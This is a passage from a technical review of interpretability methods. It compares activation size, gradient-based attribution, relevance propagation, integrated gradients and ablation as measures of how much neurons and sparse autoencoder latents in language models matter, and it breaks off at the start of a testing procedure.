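These studies don't rank latents by activation size alone, but Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Beyond Input Activations*. They gave Gemma 2 9B questions about short passages and kept only the questions it answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the latents in layer 9 either by average activation or by activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of zeroing the latent. They zeroed the highest-ranked latents on every token. The table shows how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

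| Latents zeroed | Highest average activation | Highest activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half as many as are active on the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Zeroing the ten most active latents made the model lose 8% of its correct answers, while zeroing the ten with the highest product made it lose almost half. The most active latents were therefore far from the most influential, although removing enough of them did serious damage. The two rankings were about equally good at identifying unimportant latents. Zeroing the ten lowest-ranked latents left 98.5% of answers correct when the ranking used activation size and 98.1% when it used the product. As with neurons, activation size is more reliable for identifying latents that don't matter than latents that do.

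The comparison gives the gradient method an advantage, because the gradient depends on the answer that the test measures, while average activation does not. That dependence is also the reason to use the gradient, since a latent for the passage's topic may be very active on every question about the passage without helping to pick out any particular answer.

Influential latents also worked better for steering, though they still didn't work well. Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top latents with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. With ten latents, it did so 8.0% of the time when they chose the latents by activation times gradient and 4.6% when they chose them by activation alone.

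### What observed activations cannot settle

Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that even perfect records of a latent's activations and the model's outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention on that latent will do.

In their example, two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model's output is x₂, so x₁ always equals the output too. A linear probe fitted to predict the output from x₁ has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising x₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1. But if we raise x₁ and leave x₂ alone, the output doesn't change.

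More data of the same kind can't correct the mistake. Consider a whole family of models:

output = x₂ + c · (x₁ − x₂)

The bracket is zero on every natural input, so the models give identical outputs whatever the value of c. But raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by c, which could be 0, 5 or −5. The records therefore don't determine the effect's size or sign.

Guo and colleagues' proof extends this to any intervention that, on average, moves the state in a direction along which the recorded inputs never vary. The proof allows for a broad class of possible models and covers every score computed from recorded activations and outputs, including correlations, differences between class averages and average activation. It doesn't apply when a researcher can also inspect the model's weights, because they determine the gradient, which distinguishes x₁ from x₂.

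How often the theorem applies depends on the data. In these experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between them could span at most 10 of the state's hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside that span. A larger dataset would cover more directions, so the theorem would rule out less. But a probe could still be wrong if, for instance, it attributed one latent's effect to another that usually occurs with it.

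Guo and colleagues measured the gap in SAEs for four models on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. They steered each latent by a small amount, a quarter of its score's usual spread. The gradient predicted the result almost exactly, but the probe's slope was typically more than 100 times too large, even though they had selected these latents for their large slopes.

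They also zero-ablated single latents and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change in the correct answer's log-probability. The table includes only ablations that had some effect.

| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

Guessing the sign at random would succeed half the time, so the probe looks worse than chance. The main reason to be careful with this figure is that it counts a prediction of exactly zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token before the answer, and it predicted no change for the many latents that were active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% to 37% of ablations had a non-negligible estimated effect but a probe prediction of nearly zero. In Llama the share was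 only 4%, yet the probe was right just 35% of the time, so zeros probably don't fully explain its low accuracy. The Llama figures come from only 23 latent-task pairs.

For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between latents selected 39 latents for this task. Zero-ablating the top-ranked latent changed the state four times as much as zero-ablating the 23rd-ranked latent. Yet the first ablation barely changed the probability, while the second raised it to 0.403. The 23rd-ranked latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer, and its activation could not show this because it is non-negative. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required a contrast of this kind, so it does not show how common such contrasts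 are.

In 28 comparisons, ranking latents by gradient put the one with the largest steering effect first 16 times, compared with 3 times for the feature-importance method and once for the probe's slope. In these comparisons, the steering strength equaled the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the effect predicted from the gradient was usually off by more than half the predicted value.

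Most of the scores in these experiments are correlations, statistical tests and probe slopes. The theorem applies to activation size, but the results of Shu and colleagues are more relevant as a direct experimental comparison. There is also other evidence that such scores are imperfect guides. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked latents did not steadily improve steering, whichever of several methods ranked them.

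### How often a latent is active, and how consistently it acts

How often a latent activates might be a better guide to its causal role than how strongly it activates. Sarkar and Deka tested this on 20 SAEs of four types in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (May 2026). They counted a latent as causal if its average activation times gradient, ignoring sign, exceeded a threshold. They correlated this with how often the latent was active.

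The correlation between how often a latent is active and its causal score depended on the type of SAE. In standard ReLU SAEs and two related types, it was negative, between −0.10 and −0.70, so rarely active latents were more likely to be causal. In TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, it was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the TopK rule ties how often a latent is active to how large its activations are. Their causal score includes activation size, so the positive correlation may come partly from how the score is calculated. Over all 20 SAEs, the correlation was 0.24, well below the target of 0.70 they had set in advance.

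They also found that many latents in larger SAEs are active but have little estimated effect. When they made an SAE for Gemma-2-2B 64 times as wide, the number of latents that were active at least occasionally grew 15.6-fold, but the number they counted as causal grew only 4.35-fold. This gap depends on the threshold for counting a latent as causal. With a threshold one-tenth as high, the causal count grew 21-fold, and the result failed their preregistered robustness check.

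Detecting a concept and promoting it are most likely to go together in latents for single words. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated latents that respond to one word and its variants, in every layer of several models. The word's logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but the falls were often small. For common nouns such as "chair", the average fall was 0.06, and only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1.

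The result also depended on the type of SAE. When latents from one family, LlamaScope, were ablated, the word returned to within twice its original rank in the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues call these latents locally redundant and conclude that a causal role found with one SAE family may not carry over to another. Changing the activation function did not explain the difference, so they suspect it comes from how the SAEs were trained.

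Even within a single SAE, a latent may not have one effect that could serve as its label. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's logits. Few latents changed the logits in one consistent direction. For example, removing a latent that takes part in copying may lower the logit of "enlarged" when the text requires the model to repeat that word, but lower the logit of a different word in another text. The latent supports the same operation each time, but no fixed list of tokens describes its output.

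Latents tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these usually still spread over several directions. A latent can therefore have a clear label and a causal effect without being a reliable way to control the model, since doubling its activation may strengthen "enlarged" in one text and something else in another.

### Latents that are silent when their concept is present

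Researchers often test an SAE by checking whether its decoder directions match known concept directions. In the July 2026 audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal asked whether the matching latent is active when the concept is present. Bal built a small artificial network, so that the correct answers were known, and made it pack 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network dropped 10 features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, and matched each feature to the nearest decoder direction.

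In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) were never active when their feature appeared alone, so ablating them did nothing. In the good SAE, this happened for 2 of 22 (9%). The paper's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a standard matching test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but that can't be right for most of them, because only about 11% of features in the poor SAE passed. In a later, fully reproducible run, 18 features passed in the poor SAE, and 3 of their latents (17%) were inactive when the feature appeared alone. The good SAE again had 2 of 22.

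The two silent matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. The network had stored some features as opposites along a single axis, and the SAE had learned one latent for each axis. Features 1 and 8, for example, were opposites and shared a latent. The latent was active on every input with feature 1. Feature 8 gave it a negative pre-activation, which the SAE set to zero, so monitoring the latent would never reveal feature 8, however strongly it was present.

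The same latent could still control feature 8. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other features. So a latent can work very well for steering towards a concept that it completely fails to detect. Better training doesn't remove this detection failure, because a better SAE learns the shared axis more accurately.

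The evidence for this mechanism is five pairs of opposite features in two small SAEs. Bal also audited a published GPT-2 SAE, using 83 concepts and a much looser matching test. Only 7 concepts passed, and the latent for one of them was silent. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Allowing latents to be negative

A non-negative latent can represent only one end of an axis, so an SAE must either use two latents to represent both ends or lose one end. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this constraint is a poor fit for concepts such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, which a model may represent as opposite directions.

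Their alternative, AbsTopK, changes which latents stay active. Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 4, −6, 1 and 2, and the SAE may keep two. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the largest values, 4 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps the values furthest from zero, −6 and 4, with their signs. In one example, a latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Such a latent should also be active on both members of Bal's opposite pairs.

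Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with two non-negative designs on four language models and seven tasks that involved detecting or steering concepts. They report that AbsTopK gave more accurate reconstructions and more interpretable latents. It also matched or beat difference-in-means, a steering method that needs labelled examples because it subtracts the average state on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

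*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did not reproduce the gain in accuracy, and found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK in the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement. Given these conflicting results, it is unclear whether signed latents give a better dictionary overall. Signed latents also bring back a problem seen with gated neurons, since a tool that collects only positive examples would label the latent "man".

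### When ablation picks out the wrong latents

So far, ablation has served as the check on activation size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) showed that a ranking by ablation can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on each of ten language models from several random starting points, and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one raised the prediction error. If the top latents reflect something important in the model, they should also appear in other training runs.

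In the five models with the clearest problem, the latents that seemed most important were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, the few huge and nearly constant values in a model's state. These can put 70% to 99.9% of the state's variation along a single direction. An SAE has to reproduce that direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

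Suppose the SAE has to write a value of 100 along the dominant direction and 0 along a second direction that carries ordinary content. One latent could do this with an activation of 100 and a decoder direction of (1, 0). Two latents could also do it, each with an activation of 62.5, if their decoder directions were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each would contribute 50 to the dominant direction, and their contributions of +37.5 and −37.5 to the content direction would cancel. Zeroing either latent leaves the other's contribution to the content direction uncancelled. This is a large error, so ablation does great damage even though neither latent represented any content.

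Consistent with this explanation, Delisle and Tan found in four models that removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. The damage comes from breaking a balance that this particular SAE happened to create, and another training run reaches that balance with different latents.

A penalty on activation size should discourage such pairs, since the two latents in the example need a total activation of 125 where one needs 100. The table compares TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, with ReLU SAEs that have one. It gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that have a counterpart in another run.

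| Model | Variation along one direction | TopK | ReLU with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

The problem is therefore severe for some combinations of model and SAE and absent for others. Gemma models, which many studies of latents use, are among the least affected. Adding the penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share from 6% to 95% while hardly changing reconstruction accuracy.

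Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of reproducible latents in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Ranking only the latents that don't align with the dominant direction worked about as well and needed no retraining. Neither remedy makes the dictionary as a whole much more reproducible. With the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents had a counterpart in another run, so even a latent with a clear label and a measurable effect may reflect the particular SAE more than the model.

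## What can be measured instead of activation size?

To measure how much a neuron matters to an output, we have to combine its activation with the output's sensitivity to it. The alternatives to activation size differ mainly in how they estimate that sensitivity. They range from multiplying the activation by fixed weights, which takes the least compute, to rerunning the network once for every neuron, which takes the most.

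Each score in the table estimates how much an output y would fall if we replaced a neuron's activation a with a reference value a′. A positive score means the neuron supports the output. A forward pass is one run of the network. A backward pass starts from one output and computes its gradient with respect to every activation at once.

| Measure | Score | Cost for all neurons on one input |
|---|---|---|
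| Direct contribution | (a − a′) × weight on the output | 1 forward pass |
| Activation × gradient | (a − a′) × gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Relevance propagation | (a − a′) × modified gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (a − a′) × average gradient between a′ and a | often 10 or more backward passes |
| AtP* | gradient estimate with two corrections | about 1 backward pass per layer |
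| Ablation or patching | y(a) − y(a′) | 1 forward pass per neuron |

If the reference values come from a second prompt, recording them takes one more forward pass.

### Direct contributions

In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, we calculated each neuron's direct contribution by multiplying its activation by its weight on the logit difference. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains why such contributions add up. The final state is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, and converting it into logits is linear if we hold the normalization divisor fixed. Each logit is therefore the sum of all the direct contributions to it plus a constant.

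This score leaves out indirect effects. Kramár and colleagues point out that it therefore misses neurons that only supply information to later components. It works best in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

### Activation times gradient

The gradient covers every route from a neuron to the output, including routes through later layers. When the reference value comes from a second prompt, researchers call the product attribution patching, or AtP. It takes far less compute than testing each neuron directly. For one 1,024-token prompt, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Direct testing would take 2.7 billion forward passes, while attribution patching scores every combination with two forward passes and one backward pass.

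Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared activation times gradient with the effect of ablation in an image classifier. For each of 100 photographs, they picked ten filters that scored high on another importance measure, ablated them one at a time and measured the fall in the top class's logit. The fall had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient and only 0.07 with activation. The 0.07 may partly reflect how the filters were picked, since a selected group can hide a correlation that exists across all filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that single ablations favour activation times gradient, which estimates almost the same effect that ablation measures.

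A gradient describes how the output changes only very near the recorded activation. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 3 and the output is y = min(a, 1), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Zero ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at a = 3, so the gradient and the score are both 0. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of a model's output around the input.

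Curvature can also make the score too high. If y = max(a − 1, 0) and the activation is 1.5, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.5, but zero ablation lowers the output by only 0.5.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, using rules that aim to keep the total the same. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted LRP to attribution patching by replacing the gradient with a coefficient from these rules. The method runs an ordinary backward pass but holds constant the divisor in each normalization layer, the attention weights that determine how much one token takes from another, and the factor by which GELU or SiLU multiplies a pre-activation.

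Neuron B from the "Paris" example shows why a constant factor helps. B had an activation of −0.17 and a weight of −4, so it added 0.68 to the logit difference. Suppose a single earlier neuron produced B's whole pre-activation of −0.75. Ablating the earlier neuron would set B to zero and remove the 0.68. But GELU reaches its minimum at about −0.75, where its slope is zero, so the earlier neuron's gradient score is also about zero. RelP uses GELU's factor at that point, 0.227, instead of the slope:

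−0.75 × 0.227 × (−4) = 0.68

Gated neurons need another rule because they multiply two sums. Ignoring SiLU's factor, suppose one earlier neuron supplies a gate of 2 and a plain sum of 3, giving a product of 6. Activation times gradient credits the earlier neuron with 6 through the gate and 6 through the plain sum, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication, which reduces the total to 6. Arora and colleagues, who used RelP to find their "Texas" circuit, prove that this rule keeps the total score constant through a gated MLP block.

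To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave eight language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and swapped the two names to make the reference prompt. Across 100 pairs of prompts, they compared each method's scores with the effects of actually replacing the activations. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But they summed the scores over all coordinates of a block's output, so the test is weak evidence about single neurons. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for small components such as neurons, because replacing a whole layer is a larger change, so curvature can cause larger errors in the gradient's estimate.

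RelP omits any effect that runs through the quantities it holds constant. Neuron F, which lowered the model's confidence only by making the state longer, would score zero. A neuron that mainly changes where later layers attend would score too low.

Another objection applies to LRP in general. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and that LRP can violate this. For the saturated neuron, one network could compute min(a, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a). At a = 3 the ReLU is off, so LRP treats it as multiplication by 0 and gives the neuron a score of 0. Another network could compute the same function by multiplying a by a factor that equals 1/3 at this input. If LRP holds that factor constant, the score is 1.

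### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the reference value to the recorded one. Applied to an activation, the score is:

(a − a′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a dt, with the gradient taken at a′ + t(a − a′)

For min(a, 1), the path runs from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 over the first third and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as for ablation. Computers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. With ten equal steps, the gradient is 1 at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and 0 at the other seven points, which gives a score of 0.9.

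If only one neuron's activation changes along the path, the integral equals the effect of replacing that activation, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But computing the integral would take longer than running the network again with the replacement. The method saves time only when many neurons change together and share the same backward passes. The scores then divide the joint change in the output among the neurons, and a neuron's share can differ from the effect of removing it alone.

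Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of how such a division can be debatable. Suppose two neurons have activations a = 1 and b = 3, the output is y = min(a, b), and both reference values are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, because b is never the smaller of the two. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the two values could be introduced, gives each neuron half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Ablation gives each neuron a score of 1, because removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the scores add up to twice the output.

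The original method assigns credit to inputs, such as pixels, and there are several ways to extend it to hidden neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance, which changes the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real photograph. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation:

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a) × (da/dt) dt

The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the photograph and its output on the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images because their implementation was slow. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that conductance equals integrated gradients computed along the path that a hidden layer's activations take, so it can be computed using only standard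 gradient operations.

Ablating an average of only 3.7 of the 5,484 filters, chosen for their high conductance, was enough to change the classifier's prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues also chose five filters by conductance, five by activation times gradient and five by activation, and trained a simple classifier on each set to distinguish five kinds of image. Average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% with conductance, 57% with activation times gradient and 47% with activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88%, 84% and 60%, in the same order. This second test measures what information the filters carry, which the network may not use.

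Later methods changed the integration path. According to Arora and colleagues, one common variant averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change in activation, which matches conductance only if the activation changes at a steady rate. Another variant moves the activations themselves in a straight line, as if they were inputs. Two papers that both report "integrated gradients" for neurons may therefore have computed different scores.

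### Correcting for cancellation

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, which keeps the gradient estimate but corrects two errors that can hide important components. One error occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that one token already gets almost all of it. The softmax function that converts attention scores into weights is nearly flat in this case. AtP* therefore recalculates the attention weights exactly for each replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This correction applies to the parts of an attention layer that determine the weights, not to MLP neurons.

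The other correction matters for neurons. In an earlier example, neuron D added 1.5 to the logit difference directly, and a later neuron subtracted 1.2 in response, so D's total effect was 0.3. If the gradient-based estimate of that response is 25% too large, the estimate of D's total effect becomes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and D wrongly appears to have no effect.

AtP*, the method from Kramár and colleagues, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with 11 layers, nine of D's estimates would still be 0, and blocking D's own layer would also give 0. Blocking the later neuron's layer would leave the direct effect of 1.5, so D would score 1.5/10 = 0.15. This is half the true effect, but it could be enough to put D on the list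 of neurons to test.

Researchers can use scores that estimate each component's causal effect to choose candidates, then replace the activations of the highest-ranked components one by one. This exposes any neuron whose score was too high, but not neurons whose scores were too low to make the list. To look for these, they replace the activations of random groups of the remaining neurons, compare the results for groups that contain a given neuron with those for groups that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the effects they could have missed.

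### Redundant neurons

Ablation and activation patching replace a neuron's activation and measure the effect without approximating it. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another prompt. The result can still be misleading if two neurons have the same function.

Suppose y = max(a, b) and both activations are 1. Zero-ablating either one doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested each neuron separately would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Gradients don't give a reliable answer either. If b were 0.99, activation times gradient would assign 1 to a and 0 to b, although ablating a would lower the output by only 0.01.

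Running the replacement in the opposite direction can reveal redundancy. We start with a prompt on which both neurons are at 0 and set only a to 1. The output rises to 1, so a is sufficient to produce it, although it isn't necessary. Kramár and colleagues call this direction denoising and the usual one noising. For min(a, b) with both at 1, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, but restoring only one of them to a prompt where both are 0 leaves the output at 0.

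### When later layers make up for a loss

Redundancy can also appear only after an intervention, when a later component compensates for the change. Rushing and Nanda measure this effect, called self-repair, by comparing the loss of a component's direct contribution with the actual change in the logit. If an attention head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

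"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports the effects of ablating single attention heads in several families of language models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the ablation on average, which is called self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation, even though the head had been increasing it. Some of the compensation came from small sets of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts.

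Perhaps 30% came from normalization alone, which involves no decision by any later neuron or attention head. Ablating a component often makes the state shorter, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. Where σ is the original divisor and σ′ the one after ablation:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in the divisor therefore makes the head's contribution look nearly two-fifths smaller than it is.

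An ablation can have no effect for two different reasons, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates with a small model. One component writes x, a later one writes f, and the output is x + f. In erasure, f is always −x, so the first component never affects the output, which is 0 even when that component is zero-ablated. In self-repair, f is normally 0 and the first component provides the whole output, but if it is zero-ablated, the later component supplies the missing value. Recording f in a run without ablation distinguishes the two cases.

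Something like erasure seems common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This happened mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show this pattern.

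Patrawala and colleagues then intervened on Llama 3.1 8B by scaling one layer's vector before the next layer received it. When they doubled the vector, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. They add that such extreme changes create states that do not occur in normal use, so this compensation may be a separate mechanism.

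The correction also varied across the main directions in a layer's vector. The next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. A neuron that writes in a cancelled direction can have a large activation and large write weights even though almost none of what it writes remains after the next layer. The experiments measured whole layers, so they don't show how many neurons this affects.

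### The reference value

Neuron C, with an activation of 2.0, had an effect of 1.8, 0 or 1.35 depending on the value that replaced it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do harm, which gives one reason to prefer some replacement values over others. Ablation removes information, and it can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Suppose a unit's activation is near −3 on half of all inputs and near +3 on the other half. Mean ablation would set it to its average, 0, which it never takes.

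They therefore proposed peak ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its most common value. They compared the options by replacing the activations of a random half of the units inside the attention layers of several models and measuring how often each model's top prediction was right. These units are not MLP neurons, and most of their activations are spread evenly around zero.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT (images) |
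|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Average | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Values from random tokens or pixels | 26.1% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

The first three replacements gave similar results, as expected for units centred on zero. Replacing the same units with values from random inputs did far more damage, and most of that extra damage must come from the inserted values rather than the loss of the original ones. This result doesn't count against patching from a carefully matched prompt, which changes little except the feature under study. No single choice was best throughout, since zero did better than the most common value when Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the units in RoBERTa.

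The reference value also affects self-repair. In one attention head that Rushing and Nanda chose as a clear case, zero ablation reduced the normalization divisor on every token they examined, mean ablation reduced it on 99% of them, and substituting values from other texts reduced it on 91%. Zero ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it is by rescaling everything else.

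### Activating a dormant path

Some researchers replace an activation only along one direction, which may combine many neurons. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can change the output as expected, but through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Copying activations along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model never used the neurons involved to distinguish the prompts. Suppose one neuron is +1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but has write weights of zero, so it affects nothing. A second neuron is 0 on both prompts, but would change the answer if it became active. Copying one or both values from A to B has no effect. But copying only the component along the diagonal direction, which gives the two neurons equal weight, moves prompt B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron and changes the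 answer.

In real MLP blocks, many combinations of neuron activations add nothing to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per block but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so at least 2,304 of these combinations are linearly independent.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in one of these blocks. They used sentences that mention Mary and John and stop just before saying whom John gave something to, so the right next word is "Mary". They trained a direction so that replacing the activations along it would make the model favour the wrong name. This removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the two names, but only 13.5% once they took out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Replacing all the block's activations increased the difference by 8%, making the model slightly more confident in the right name.

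A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Removing the part that the relevant attention heads ignore reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and replacing the whole state had an effect of 123.6%. Values above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because all information from earlier layers has to pass through it, and checking how a direction works as well as whether it changes the output.

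Patching a single neuron does not combine a disconnected neuron with a dormant one. But intervening on several neurons can still create combinations of activations that no input produces, and a search for the largest effect may tend to select those combinations.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

If attribution picks out the right neurons, a small set of them should be enough to produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much higher the logit was for the correct verb form ("are" after "The parents") than for the incorrect one ("is"). They ranked neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

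They judged each circuit by two numbers. Let m be the average logit difference on the test sentences:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

completeness = (m with only the rest intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

Intact neurons keep their own activations, while all others are set to their average values. Suppose the full model scores 5, and scores 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If the model scores 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it scores 1.4 with everything except the circuit intact, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

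Completeness, the second measure, can reveal redundancy that faithfulness misses. Suppose the output is max(a, b) and both activations are 1. A circuit that contains only a has perfect faithfulness. But b, which the circuit omits, also gives the full output on its own, so completeness is 1, the worst result.

About 200 neurons chosen by RelP, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons, came close to perfect on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match that performance, and it required ten backward passes compared with one for RelP. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without a paired prompt, using zero as the reference value.

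Earlier studies had found neuron circuits much larger than circuits of SAE latents, partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the write weights have mixed the neurons' activations. Circuits made from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller, and with RelP they were about as compact as circuits of SAE latents.

This is strong evidence that attribution can find neurons that control a specific behaviour. It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary writing, because the test sentences followed the same templates as those used for ranking. RelP's advantage also depends on the type of component. On a benchmark for ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and a plain gradient estimate both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

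### Examples chosen by relevance

Attribution scores can also replace activation size in the choice of examples for labelling a neuron. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* proposes<br>

 relevance maximization, a method that looks for the inputs on which a neuron contributed most to a prediction, using LRP scores. In this 2022 work, the prediction can be the correct class, the class the network chose or any other class, so one neuron can have different examples for different outputs.

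A gallery of the texts with neuron B's highest activations would leave out every text on which B supports "Paris", because B supports it only when its activation is negative. Ranking texts by B's contribution to "Paris" would put those where its activation is near −0.17 first.

The choice of which output to measure matters just as much. Neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B writes towards "again", and its highest activations fall on words such as "door". Because the neuron is in the last layer, its weight on the "again" logit is fixed apart from normalization, so ranking texts by its contribution to "again" would still put texts with "door" near the top. Ranking them by its contribution to the token the model predicts would probably favour texts containing "once again", where the neuron supports the predicted word.

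### A procedure for testing a neuron

1. State the output as a number, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", because a neuron's effect depends on which outputs are compared.
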